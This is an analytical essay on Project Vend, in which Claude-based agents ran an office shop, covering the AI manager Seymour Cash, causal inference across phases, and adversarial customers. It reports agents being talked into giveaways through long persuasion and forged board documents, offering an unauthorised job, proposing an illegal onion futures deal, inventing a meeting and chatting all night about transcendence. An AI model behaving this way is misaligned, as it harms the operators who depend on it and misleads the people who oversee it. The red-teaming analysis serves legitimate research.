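Petersson told Latent Space that Claudius needed a manager because it did not put money first. Andon Labs therefore created Seymour Cash and told it, as forcefully as possible, to be a capitalist and always care about profit.

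Seymour had a tool for setting "objectives and key results", a common way for companies to turn broad aims into numbers, and could use it to tell Claudius to sell 100 items in a week or to make no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the agents, where the two also discussed strategy. In a message that Anthropic published, Seymour announced that it had to approve every financial decision and that every price had to leave a margin of at least 50%. If the margin is the share of the price that is profit, a drink that cost the shop $1 would have to sell for at least $2.

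Some of these targets had little to do with profit. Claudius could have met both example targets by selling 100 items in a week at cost, without earning anything. The published message also set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, and even sales at a loss would count towards it. Seymour put revenue so far at $2,649.20 and the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which add up to about $64 less than $15,000. The error is small, but a spreadsheet would have avoided it, and keeping track of the numbers was Seymour's job.

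Andon Labs put Clothius in charge of merchandise because T-shirts, hats and other branded goods had become some of the most frequent requests. That left Claudius to sell food and drink.

### What the manager approved

Anthropic reports that after Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. Seymour also denied more than 100 requests from Claudius to be lenient with a customer, but it approved about eight times as many as it denied.

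A good manager might approve most requests, because sensible employees ask for an exception only when they have a good case. A high approval rate therefore does not by itself show that a manager is lax. Having to ask may also have discouraged weak requests, which would help explain the drop in discounts.

The refunds are harder to defend. Under Seymour, the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled. Anthropic points out that both give up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount usually gives up only part. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a shop could cut its discounts sharply and be no better off.

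| Invented example | Before the manager | After the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts of $3 each | 100, costing $300 | 20, costing $60 |
| Refunds of $12 each | 10, costing $120 | 30, costing $360 |
| Total given away | $420 | $420 |

The shop in the example makes 50 concessions instead of 110 and still gives away the same amount.

More generally, suppose discounts cost D dollars before Seymour arrived and refunds cost R. If the average discount and refund stay the same size, the shop saves 0.8D on discounts and pays an extra 2R in refunds, so it gains only if D is more than 2.5 times R. In the example, D is exactly 2.5 times R, so the shop breaks even. With giveaways worth G and store credits worth C, the shop gains if 0.8D + 0.5G is greater than 2R + C. Anthropic published the percentage changes but not the dollar amounts, so readers can't tell whether the real shop gained.

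Some of the refunds may also have been owed to customers. Customers could now pay in advance, so the shop had to refund them if an order never arrived. Refunds could also have risen because there were more shops and more orders. A more useful record would give refunds as a share of orders and separate refunds for failed deliveries from those given as favours.

### Two agents on one model

Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour was strict at first. Claudius would then describe a customer's difficult situation, Seymour would agree to an exception, and after enough discussion the two would hold the same view. Anthropic attributes this to their shared underlying model, which gave them many of the same weaknesses. A speaker in the video that Learning Library transcribed calls the two roles "just too similar" for Claude to fill both.

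A second check helps most when the two checkers make different mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Claudius accepts one bad deal in five and that Seymour, judging independently, also accepts one in five. Only one bad deal in 25 gets past both. If Seymour instead accepts exactly the same bad deals as Claudius, one in five still gets through. The real pair was somewhere in between, since Seymour denied more than 100 requests.

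Petersson's slightly different hypothesis is that both agents remain helpful assistants underneath their instructions. When they talk to each other for hours, their context windows fill with their own messages instead of outside information, and they drift back towards the behaviour they were trained for. Backlund had noticed something similar with customers in 2025. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Claudius usually resisted tricks that took one or two messages, but always gave in when someone built up a story over ten or more. Claudius may have got Seymour to give in the same way, by pleading for its customers at length.

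The explanations suggest different remedies. If the shared model is the problem, Seymour should run on another model. If long conversations are the problem, Seymour could stay on the same model but judge each request in a fresh context that contains only the facts. Backlund said in 2026 that Andon Labs had done too little to explore which set-up suits the agents.

Staff sometimes woke up to find that Seymour and Claudius had been messaging each other all night, drifting into capital letters and talk of "eternal transcendence". In one message, one of them celebrated nearly 13 hours in which the business had gone from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" on four continents. Andon Labs once grouped the agents' messages by meaning and found a cluster that a language model labelled as religious and existential.

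Running a shop probably did not cause this tendency, since Anthropic had described something similar in its safety report on the Claude 4 models. But the management structure gave the two agents a channel of their own, where they could keep talking with no customer present. These conversations produced nothing and used up tokens, which cost money. Firmer instructions eventually stopped Seymour's all-night rambling. Newer models may need less correction. A host of Latent Space, who had read Anthropic's published tests, said that Claude Mythos, a 2026 model, ends such conversations.

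### Procedures and separate trades

Anthropic had more praise for the procedures. It considered the rule that Claudius must research prices and delivery times before quoting them one of its most effective changes. In its view, the project had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy, because checklists give an organisation a memory that keeps employees from repeating common mistakes. This was almost literally true for Claudius, because the model receives the instructions in its system prompt with every request, while a lesson from a bad sale in April may have dropped out of its context window by May.

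The procedure's research step also brought in a supplier's actual price, which stayed the same however sympathetic the customer was, while Seymour's approval added only a second opinion from the same model. This may be why the procedure worked better, but Anthropic changed so much else at the same time that it is hard to be sure.

Anthropic also considered Clothius more successful than Seymour, partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's. Its most popular custom product, an Anthropic-branded stress ball, made a margin of more than 40%, according to The Decoder. Hats with the shop's own name on them sold at a 50% loss, and Anthropic is not entirely sure why they were so cheap. Seymour had demanded a 50% margin, so either its rule came too late to affect the hats or the agents did not follow it.

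Merchandise may also be easier to sell. Staff could get Coke Zero free from the fridge instead of buying it from Claudius, but they couldn't get custom T-shirts there. Clothius even made a profit on some types of tungsten cube, partly because doing so became much easier after Andon Labs got its laser etching machine.

### Decisions that the structure did not catch

A product engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Seymour responded enthusiastically. After finding wholesale prices of 50 to 80 cents a pound, it proposed a contract for 400 pounds at 65 cents, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and either the engineer or the shop would then pay the other the difference between 65 cents and the actual price. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts,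 and Seymour cancelled the plan.

The agents had looked up prices, as the procedure required, but the procedure did not include checking the law. A checklist covers only the mistakes someone has anticipated, so part of a manager's job is to catch the others.

The contract was also bad business. An agent instructed to put profit first had agreed to bet on the price of onions. Seymour's terms included no fee for taking that risk, and the shop would not have sold any onions. If the price had risen to $1 a pound, the shop would have owed the engineer $140, and if it had fallen to 50 cents, the engineer would have owed the shop $60.

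Claudius also responded poorly to shoplifting. When an employee reported that several people had been taking items without paying, Claudius asked which items, so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way of finding out who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer, offering $10 an hour. A colleague objected that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum. Claudius backed down and added that the job would have needed Seymour's approval anyway.

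Claudius mentioned the need for approval only after someone challenged the offer. Such a rule works only if the agent follows it before making promises. The rule on purchases was much firmer, because Claudius could not complete a checkout by itself.

The disputed election took place before Seymour started work, when Andon Labs asked Claudius to hold a vote on the new manager's name. One participant claimed Tim Cook, the head of Apple, had said that all of Apple's employees supported a particular name, and Claudius added 164,000 votes. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague convinced Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for this name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had won the job.

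Accounts differ on how this ended. Anthropic says the people overseeing the project had to take control back and give it to Seymour, while Petersson recalled that the man resigned the next day. In either case, Claudius had accepted a new boss because of a chat thread, where an ordinary shop assistant would have checked with the owner. The weakness remained after the election. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later staged what an article in To Vima calls "a boardroom coup" against Seymour.

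In December 2025, Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed a lot of human support. Some of it was physical work, but people also had to rescue the agents from situations like the onion and shoplifting cases. In both, an employee who happened to read the conversation did what a manager should have done.

### The manager in 2026

The founders reported better results in an interview that Latent Space published on 4 June 2026. By then the shop was running on the latest Sonnet model, and Backlund said the two agents had divided the work quite nicely. Seymour took on new projects, such as a plan to sell a mystery box, while Claudius handled the daily requests. Claudius also quoted prices that were too low less often, so it needed less supervision.

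If Backlund is right, Seymour now does less of the job Andon Labs created it to do. Like Clothius, it now has its own separate work, which fits Anthropic's view that clear roles help more than pressure from a manager. But Backlund was giving his impression from following the agents' work, and he offered no new figures for discounts, refunds or approvals to compare with those from 2025.

The agents still had trouble coordinating. Seymour told Claudius not to buy an item, but Claudius read the message too late and bought it. Seymour complained that this was the third time Claudius had failed to follow its orders, and threatened a talk about its job. A reprimand doesn't make messages arrive in time, but software that let only one agent at a time buy a given item would have prevented the mistake.

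Petersson was more enthusiastic at a *Fortune* conference that week. Lichtenberg reports him saying that after six months the office shop was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that after a year he did not think humans could do much better. No human had run the shop for comparison. In the Latent Space interview, Petersson said that models were still far worse than a person would be at the simulated vending business, although the human score was Andon Labs' best guess.

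## What comparing the phases can show about causes

The shop lost a lot of money in April and May 2025 and made money steadily from October. A company that wants its own agent would like to know which change to copy, since a newer model, a set of procedures and an AI manager cost different amounts. Finding out would require separating the effect of each change from those of the others and from whatever would have happened anyway.

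### The missing comparison

Take one week in November 2025. To learn what the new set-up did for the shop that week, we would need to know how much the old set-up would have made in the same week, from the same customers. But the old set-up was not running. If Y(new) is the week's profit under the new set-up and Y(old) is the profit in that same week under the old one, then the effect of the change is

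Y(new) − Y(old)

and the accounts can only ever contain one of the two numbers. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Comparing the phases means using a number from an earlier week in place of the missing one. The difference between November and April then has two parts:

Y_Nov(new) − Y_Apr(old) = [Y_Nov(new) − Y_Nov(old)] + [Y_Nov(old) − Y_Apr(old)]

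The first bracket is the effect of the new set-up. The second is how much the results would have changed between April and November if the shop had kept the old set-up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop lost $100 in a week of April and made $50 in a week of November, an improvement of $150. If the old set-up would have lost only $20 in that November week, because customers had stopped asking for discounts, then $70 of the improvement came from the new set-up and $80 from the change in customers' behavior. The accounts would show only the $150 total.

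The *Wall Street Journal* trial came closest to showing how the old set-up would have performed at Anthropic in the later period, because Anthropic brought that set-up back for it. According to the newsroom account in To Vima, Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7 in November 2025 and went more than $1,000 into the red. Time alone had evidently not fixed the old set-up. But the reporters were new to Claudius and keen to get the better of it, while Anthropic's employees had been dealing with it for months, so the newsroom's losses are a poor estimate of what the old set-up would have lost at Anthropic that month.

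### What changed together

A confounder is something that changes along with the thing being tested and could also explain the result. In Project Vend, nearly every change is a confounder for the others.

| What changed | How it could have raised profit by itself |
|---|---|
| Model | Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 may have judged prices and requests better than Sonnet 3.7 |
| Instructions | Firmer prompts discouraged unwise discounts |
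| Tools | Claudius could see what stock had cost and collect payment before ordering |
| Procedures | Claudius researched a price before quoting it |
| Manager | Seymour Cash refused some concessions |
| Merchandise agent | Clothius sold goods that staff could not get free from the office fridge |
| Locations | New machines brought new customers |
| Product mix | Some custom goods had high margins |
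| Customers' behaviour | Staff grew tired of pressing for deals |

These changes also came at different times, with no clear boundary between the phases. By June 2025, when Anthropic published its report on the first month, Andon Labs had already given Claudius better tools.

The first seven rows of the table are changes that the engineers could each have made or not made, which gives 2⁷, or 128, possible set-ups. A shop that adds the changes one at a time and keeps each of them goes through only eight. The actual number of possible set-ups is higher than 128, because there were three models and "tools" covers at least half a dozen separate additions.

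Eight set-ups would be enough to value each change if the effects added up. With plenty of stable weeks in each, we could subtract one set-up's profit from the next. But some of the changes almost certainly depended on one another. Anthropic says that Claudius did its price checks with its new research tools and that these "helped a lot as well". Suppose that a web browser alone adds $10 a week, because Claudius seldom uses it, and that an instruction to check prices alone also adds $10, because the old search tool finds little. Together they add $100. Whichever is introduced second will then appear to be worth $90. One shop can go through the changes in only one order, so its accounts would make one of them look nine times as valuable as the other.

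The last two rows are harder to classify because the engineers did not choose them directly. If customers stopped asking for discounts because Seymour kept refusing, that was part of Seymour's effect, but if they were just bored, it was a confounder. Anthropic leans towards boredom, saying that its staff had begun to tire of pressuring Claudius for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks, and that the novelty may have been wearing off.

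### Looking for a break in the chart

Researchers often have to judge the effect of a change that happened once, to everyone, without a control group. A common method is the interrupted time series, in which they measure an outcome many times before and after the change and check whether its level or trend shifts at that point. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call it arguably the "next best" approach when nobody can assign the change at random.

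*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) illustrates the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. The data covered 59 months of hospital admissions for acute heart trouble, with at least 600 admissions each month. After the ban, admissions were about 11% lower than expected from the earlier trend.

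The equation behind this, in the form to which Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected it in 2020, is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Xₜ + β₃(t − T₀)Xₜ

Here Yₜ is the outcome at time t, and Xₜ is 0 before the change at T₀ and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, and β₁ is the trend before the change. The effect appears in β₂, a sudden jump, and in β₃, a change in the slope. Extending the old trend past T₀ estimates the missing number, Y(old).

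Leaving out the old trend can make a change look effective when it isn't. Suppose a shop loses $95 in its first week, and its weekly profit then improves by $5 every week as its customers settle down. After 20 weeks the owner makes a change that has no effect. The shop loses an average of $47.50 a week in the first 20 weeks and makes an average of $52.50 a week in the next 20, so a plain before-and-after comparison would attribute a gain of $100 a week to the change. The equation would attribute the whole improvement to the old trend, β₁, and correctly estimate that the change had no effect.

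Anthropic's chart of the shop's performance looks well suited to this method because it marks events such as the arrival of the customer database and the opening of each new machine. The weekly profit chart that The Decoder describes covers about 40 weeks, from March to December 2025. That might be enough to measure the effect of one change with one date. Seven changes would require an equation with 16 coefficients, and each set-up would have only about five weeks of data even if the engineers had spaced the changes evenly. A single bad batch of tungsten cubes dominated the first month's result, and a similar loss could create or hide a break in a five-week stretch.

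Lopez Bernal and colleagues also tell researchers to decide what kind of change they expect before looking at the results. A new model should probably cause a sudden jump, whereas a customer database might help gradually as it fills up. There were so many events that someone who looks at the chart first can easily match a rise with one that came just before it.

The dates do little to establish why the steady profits began. Seymour's published message to Claudius set a target for the third quarter, so if it meant the calendar quarter, Seymour was at work before October. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, and the shop's last change of model that year probably came soon afterwards. The new model may have made the difference, or Seymour may have needed some weeks to have an effect. The time of year could also explain the profits, since any office has busy and quiet seasons,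 and a chart running from March to December doesn't contain a full year to compare.

### What else could produce the same curve

The central assumption of interrupted time series analysis is that nothing else affecting the outcome changes at the time of the intervention. Linden (2026), in *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis*, calls this a strong assumption when there is only a single series. Researchers usually guard against other causes by adding a place where the change did not happen. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, give the example of new driving laws in San Diego and Arizona. Trends in road deaths changed there but not in El Paso, where the law had stayed the same, which makes a region-wide cause less likely.

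New York and London cannot serve as controls the way El Paso did. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that a control must be exposed to the same outside events as the main series but unaffected by the change. The new shops were part of the same business, under the same management, and they opened while the changes were under way, so they had no long earlier record to compare. If Anthropic had put Seymour in charge of London some months before San Francisco, the two shops could have served as controls for each other.

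Comparing products can sometimes substitute for comparing locations. The rule about researching prices applied to requests for new products, so it should have raised margins on those but had little effect on margins for items already on the shelf, such as canned drinks. If both margins rose by the same amount, the rule would be an unlikely explanation. The comparison is imperfect, because a better model might also help most with unusual requests, but Andon Labs could make it from existing sales records without running a new experiment.

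Another difficulty is carry-over, where the effects of one set-up last into the next. If one agent buys 40 metal cubes at a bad price, its successor has to sell them. Claudius also kept notes, so a later model could pick up an earlier one's mistakes along with its useful lists of suppliers. Customers also remember which stories worked. In the newsroom, the second version of Claudius took over a shop where everything was free, and To Vima quotes Seymour reporting that it had stopped the promotion and was waiting for sales. Some of the second version's early results therefore depended on the stock and habits the first had left. Anthropic also introduced Seymour and the better model together, so the trial could not show which of them temporarily restored order.

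Carry-over can make a new set-up look better than it is, as well as harm it. Sonnet 4.5 would have inherited months of customer records and tested suppliers, and it might have done much worse without them.

The engineers also made many of their changes, including the addition of Seymour, because the shop was doing badly. This is a sensible way to run a shop, but it makes changes look better than they are. A very bad week is usually partly the result of bad luck, so the next week is likely to be closer to normal whatever anyone does, an effect called regression to the mean. Similarly, if a council puts a speed camera at a junction just after an unusual number of accidents, accidents there are likely to fall even if the camera has no effect.

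Regression to the mean can have a large effect. Suppose a shop breaks even on average, and its weekly profits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100. The owner tries a new idea after every week with a loss of more than $100, which happens about one week in six. Those weeks average a loss of about $153. If the new idea does nothing, the weeks that follow average zero, so a useless idea will appear to raise weekly profit by about $153 on average.

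Linden notes that many observations before a change give some protection, since they show whether the last bad week was typical. Regression to the mean is also a weak explanation for the shop's overall record, because returning to its average after a bad spell cannot keep a shop profitable every week from October to December if that average is a loss. It is a much better explanation for why any one fix seemed to work immediately.

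Finally, the new inventory system may have changed the business and also made its profit figures more accurate. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn about changes in recording that coincide with the change under study. Nobody has reported that a change in recording distorted the shop's accounts, and it could hardly turn heavy losses into steady profits, but it could affect a comparison of margins on particular products.

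### Which claims survive

The shop did better in the later weeks, when it had the later package of models, tools, procedures and staff, and none of these difficulties casts doubt on that. The package very likely caused a good part of the improvement, though how large a part is unknown. Some of the worst early losses came from quoting prices without knowing the cost, and the package dealt directly with that. Petersson's remark to Lichtenberg that the shop became boring after six months fits a lasting improvement, but it also concerns the package as a whole.

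Comparing the phases cannot show that Seymour, the manager, helped. Discounts fell sharply after Seymour arrived, but in the same report Anthropic also credits better prompts with reducing unwise discounts and says that customers had grown tired of asking. The comparison also cannot confirm Anthropic's suspicion that the shop became profitable in spite of Seymour. Seymour may have been useless, harmful, or slightly helpful in a shop where other changes mattered more.

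Comparing the phases also does not show how much the newer models contributed. The Decoder attributes the success mainly to procedures and tools, under the heading that structure drives profitability "more than raw intelligence". Anthropic praises the procedures but does not rank them above the models. To do so, it would have to know how Sonnet 3.7 performed with the new procedures, or how Sonnet 4.5 performed without them. Random assignment, which economists have long used for such questions, could answer them, but even one month with Sonnet 3.7 in the new scaffold would have been informative.

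### Reading causes in the logs

The engineers were trying to make a shop work, so it would have been odd to hold back six promising improvements in order to measure a seventh. They also had a written record of what the agent read, wrote and did, which most people who evaluate a smoking ban lack. Such a record can support the kind of argument accident investigators make. They can often establish why an aircraft crashed without a second aircraft for comparison, because they can follow the sequence of events from a broken part to the crash.

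Suppose a customer asks for a metal cube. Claudius writes in its reasoning that $40 sounds fair, then searches for suppliers as instructed, finds that the cheapest charges $60, and quotes $85. We hardly need a control group to conclude that the search prevented a sale at a loss, because the log records the price Claudius was about to offer and every step between the search and the quote.

It is harder to show that the instruction caused the search, because a newer model might have looked up the price without it. Still, this kind of question is easier to test on an agent than on a patient or a city. *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference* explains that one would have to rewind time to give the same subject the other treatment. Engineers can come fairly close to that with a language model. If they have saved everything in its context window, they can remove the instruction, run the model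 again many times from the same point, since its answer will vary, and see how often it still searches. They could not find out how the customer would have reacted to a different price, but they could learn how much the instruction affected the model's decision to search.

Petersson told Latent Space that Andon Labs had varied the wording of the prompts in its simulation and found that models behaved less aggressively as the instructions placed less weight on profit. Because those tests changed the instructions on purpose, they are stronger evidence about the effect of instructions than anything in the comparison of phases, although the business was simulated.

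Some mechanisms need even less interpretation because they work through a payment or a bill that anyone can check, so it matters little what the model was thinking. If a customer never pays through the link Claudius sends, and Claudius therefore never orders the item, the shop cannot be left with it. Invoices could show how much Andon Labs saved on each engraved cube after buying its own laser machine.

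Logs are much weaker evidence about total profit. Each of Seymour's refusals may have prevented a particular concession, but adding them up would not give Seymour's effect on the shop. Seymour approved far more requests than it refused, and some customers may have received a refund or store credit instead of the discount. Claudius might also have turned down some of the refused requests itself if there had been no manager to ask.

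The examples are also ones that someone happened to notice and chose to include, and Backlund acknowledged in the same interview that Andon Labs is probably missing some things in the logs. A striking exchange can show that a mechanism exists. To argue that the mechanism explains the shop's profits, someone would need to go through all the orders, or a random sample, and count the cases in which it failed as well as those in which it worked.

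The model's own explanations deserve little weight, since Claudius once invented a meeting with security staff. Anthropic had the messages and notes from that episode but still could not identify the cause.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have given in to the reporters in the newsroom because its context window filled up. A log would not be enough to test this either. It can show how full the window was when Claudius gave in, but some of what filled it was the reporters' persuasion, including one exchange of more than 140 messages, so the pressure on Claudius grew along with the length of the history. To separate the two, Andon Labs could give the agent the same final message after an equally long history of ordinary snack orders.

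## Employees and journalists as customers

Claudius served the staff of an AI company and later a newsroom. Unlike most vending machine customers, both groups enjoyed provoking it, and many of the messages that filled its context window came from people trying to outwit it. A shop's results depend on its customers as well as its agent, so the same agent could look incompetent in one building and competent in another.

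These customers could have affected the results because they were an unusual selection of people, knew they were part of an experiment, were new to the shop, and copied one another. Correcting for these effects requires knowing which is at work, because recruiting different customers would not stop the novelty from wearing off, and people could still copy one another after it had.

### An unusual selection of people

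Anthropic called its employees "not entirely typical customers" and wrote that they tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. Many knew how language models work and where they tend to fail, and some looked for weaknesses in Claude as their job. Logan Graham, who leads the team that stress-tests each new Claude model, says in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that a team member got $200 out of Claudius by insisting that it had already promised a discount. The shop lost about the same amount in its first month.

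The staff also had nothing to lose if the shop went bankrupt, since they could still get free drinks from the fridge next to it. Anthropic employees who lied to Claudius did not risk trouble with the police, as someone who lied to a corner shop for $200 would. They got a good story and could fairly claim to have helped with research.

Ordinary customers might not have made the shop more profitable. Anthropic's staff bought things that few other offices would want, and some of them overpaid. In a message quoted by CBS News, one employee wondered why they had just spent $15 on 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a kind of sweet. Andon Labs also found that well-meaning customers sometimes reminded an agent of its profit goal, which helped to balance the constant exploitative requests. Strangers would be much less likely to warn a vending machine that its prices were too low. Employees therefore both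 raised and lowered the shop's profit, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

### Taking part in an experiment

The *New Yorker* writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus spent months reporting on Anthropic. In Fresh Air's radio interview *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026), he says that employees quickly realised the shop would be a fun experiment in which they could push Claude's limits. They asked for fentanyl and medieval weapons. In *What Is Claude?*, he adds that one employee wanted browser cookies to eat. This resembles the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently when they know that researchers are studying them.

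Anthropic's staff presumably don't ask for things like fentanyl at an ordinary shop counter, so this effect would remain even if they were perfectly representative of office workers. To measure it, Andon Labs could run the same agent on two floors of one company and tell both that an AI runs the shop, but describe it as a research project on one floor and as the new snack supplier on the other. If the odd requests came mainly from the research floor, the experiment would be causing them. If they came equally from both, the people would be the more likely cause.

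The agent might also recognize or suspect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A stream of customers with implausible stories is a strong clue. Andon Labs wrote in August 2025 that it might move to less hostile settings if models improved enough to become aware of their unusual situation. An agent that suspected a test might be more careful in an AI company's lunchroom than in a dentist's waiting room, and its record in the lunchroom would then overstate how well it would perform elsewhere.

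### When customers lose interest

A new shop attracts people who are curious about it but don't particularly want anything it sells, and their curiosity fades. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that red teaming by its own staff had slowed after many months, and that an AI-run business in the office had started to seem surprisingly normal. It suggested that this was itself worth researching.

An agent can look more competent than it is when customers lose interest in testing it. Suppose customers make A attempts a week to get something they shouldn't, a share p of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the shop L dollars. The shop then loses A × p × L dollars a week. That loss can fall by the same amount whether the agent improves, which lowers p, or customers get bored, which lowers A.

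| | Early weeks | Later, with a better agent | Later, with bored customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a week | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Share that succeed | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Cost of each success | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Weekly loss | $120 | $30 | $30 |

The agent in the last column is still as easy to fool as it was at the start. If its owner moved it to a new office where people tried to fool it 20 times a week, it would lose $120 again.

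The share of attempts that succeed can also change even if the agent doesn't. Casual pranksters probably give up first, which leaves the more skilful ones. Anthropic's staff also moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price or getting Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji. The number of unwise discounts could therefore have fallen while the total number of attempts stayed the same. The cost of each success would also have changed, since an emoji is free and a gold bar is expensive.

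Andon Labs could deal with much of this with fairly little effort by making a fixed set of attempts on a copy of the agent every month, reworded so that the agent could not recognise them from its notes. The number of attempts would then stay constant, so a fall in successes would be much better evidence that the agent had improved.

Novelty affects sales too. Somebody may buy a tungsten cube because it is funny to buy one from an AI, but few people want a second one. As the novelty wears off, a shop may lose less money to tricks but also sell fewer amusing objects, so the change in profit will reflect both effects.

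### When customers copy one another

Most simple statistical methods assume that observations are independent, meaning that knowing how one customer behaves doesn't help you predict how the next will. Strangers using a drinks machine at a railway station are roughly independent, but the customers at Anthropic were not, because they talked to Claudius in a shared Slack channel and could read what it had agreed to for other people.

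One engineer's request for a tungsten cube set off what Lewis-Kraus calls "near-universal demand", and people at the company said that cubes sat on almost every desk. Because one request prompted the others, the orders were not independent evidence that office workers want tungsten. On one day in April 2025, underpriced cubes reduced Claudius's net worth by 17%.

Customers also picked up tricks from each other and improved them. Andon Labs describes an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 that announced a Happy Hour, in which everything cost $1, including special orders. It agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. One customer asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A second customer then asked for a thousand of these credits, and the agent let that customer pay the $1,000 bill out of the new credit, which left almost $49,000 to spend. The first customer's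 request would have cost the shop $49 at most, and the second customer might never have thought of the idea alone. The agent cancelled Happy Hour orders only after someone had questioned whether the offer was financially viable and the agent had asked Andon Labs for guidance.

Copying has two consequences for anyone who reads the results. One is that a large number of customers can contain surprisingly little information. If ρ is the correlation between any two customers' results, then n customers tell you about as much as

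n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Andon Labs had more than 500 users across seven machines by August 2025. Suppose ρ is 0.1, an invented but modest figure. If all 500 shared one office, they would be worth about 10 independent customers, and adding thousands more would never raise the number above 10. If they worked in seven separate offices of about 70 people each, they would be worth about 62. New offices therefore add much more information than new customers in the same office, provided the offices do not influence one another. Employees of AI companies know people at other AI companies and read many of the same posts, so the true figure is probably lower than 62.

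A long run of refusals is also less reassuring when employees share their tricks. If 30 colleagues read the same thread and all fail with variations of the same trick, the agent has passed something closer to one test than to 30.

The other consequence is that losses can grow out of proportion to the agent's weakness. Suppose each person who gets away with a trick leads, on average, 0.9 others to get away with it. One success then leads to a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10 successes, including the first. If a slightly better model brings the average down to 0.8, the total falls to 5, so the losses halve although the agent is only a little harder to fool. Moving the conversations from a shared channel to private messages could have the same effect without improving the agent, because fewer people would see what worked. If the average is above 1, the trick keeps spreading until everyone who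 wants to use it has done so or someone stops it.

### Free safety testing and its price

Andon Labs saw an advantage in having unusual customers. It reported that on most days people made several attempts to fool each of its machines. Even two a day at seven machines would add up to about 400 a month, and the company did not have to pay for any of them. It called this a way to crowdsource safety testing, and in August 2025 it considered the benefit worth the risk that it might "sacrifice some realism".

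A company would struggle to find better free testers than employees and journalists, who can expose an agent's worst failures early, when ordinary customers might take years to find them. But these testers choose their own tests and tend to try whatever is funny. They have little reason to repeat a failed attempt or record how many they made. A month of such testing could pass without anyone trying a dull but expensive fraud, such as slightly inflating an invoice.

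Petersson gave another reason for caution on the Latent Space podcast. When a host brought up customers who work at Anthropic and are trying to test Claude, he replied that "the distribution of humans here is very narrow". Five hundred similar people will think of many similar tricks. The narrowness matters more for realism, because sampling more people of the same kind does not correct it. If AI researchers order ten times as many novelty items as other office workers, data from seven AI companies will overestimate demand for those items as much as data from one, while appearing more precise.

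### The *Wall Street Journal* newsroom

After testing by its own staff slowed, Anthropic gave reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* control of Claudius so that they could try both the phase-one and phase-two set-ups. Anthropic called this an adversarial environment it did not control. The machine arrived in mid-November 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313*, and the newspaper published its account on 18 December.

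Wilkins retells the newspaper's story of the three-week trial in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. At first, Claudius told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then the newspaper opened the Slack channel to about 70 journalists. Over more than 140 messages, the investigative reporter Katherine Long persuaded Claudius to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", two hours on a Monday when everything in the machine would be free. Another employee convinced it that charging at any time was against company policy, and the prices stayed at zero. Others persuaded it to sell more than snacks, and it ordered bottles of wine, a live betta fish and the PlayStation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that the PlayStation was for "marketing purposes". Claudius gave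 away nearly its entire stock.

The phase-two set-up added Seymour Cash, who stopped the free promotion. Long then produced forged documents in which the company's board suspended Seymour's authority and all profit-making sales, and everything became free again. The Decoder says both agents accepted the documents without question, while Wilkins says Seymour resisted for a while before giving in.

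Reports of the loss vary. The newspaper's headline put it at hundreds of dollars, The Decoder put it at more than $1,000, and Wilkins reports that Claudius ended about $1,000 in debt. The advertising trade publication AdExchanger's *Anthropic’s Vending Machine Goes Rogue; OpenAI Won’t Take Its Medicine* (2025) says the shop spent more than twice its budget. Some of these figures may measure different things. If the shop started with $1,000 and ended $1,000 in debt, it would have lost $2,000, which would fit AdExchanger's description but not the headline.

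If the loss was more than $1,000, the newsroom shop lost money more than six times as fast as the first shop at Anthropic, which lost between $200 and $250 in about five weeks. The reporters began with the same model, Sonnet 3.7, so much of the difference probably came from the people. Some of it came from the purchases they allowed. A PlayStation 5 costs several hundred dollars, far above the $80 limit on orders without approval, so a person must have allowed that purchase. A newsroom has less reason than a business to stop such an order, because a shop that buys a games console and a live fish makes a better story than one that makes a profit.

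An agent can fail more often in a larger group without changing, so Claudius may not have begun to lower its guard after the channel opened, as Wilkins writes it did. If each person independently has a 2% chance of persuading it to make everything free, the chance that at least one person succeeds is about 10% in a group of five and 76% in a group of 70. After one success, everyone can take free goods. The length of Long's conversation may also have mattered, and the trial could not separate its effect from that of group size.

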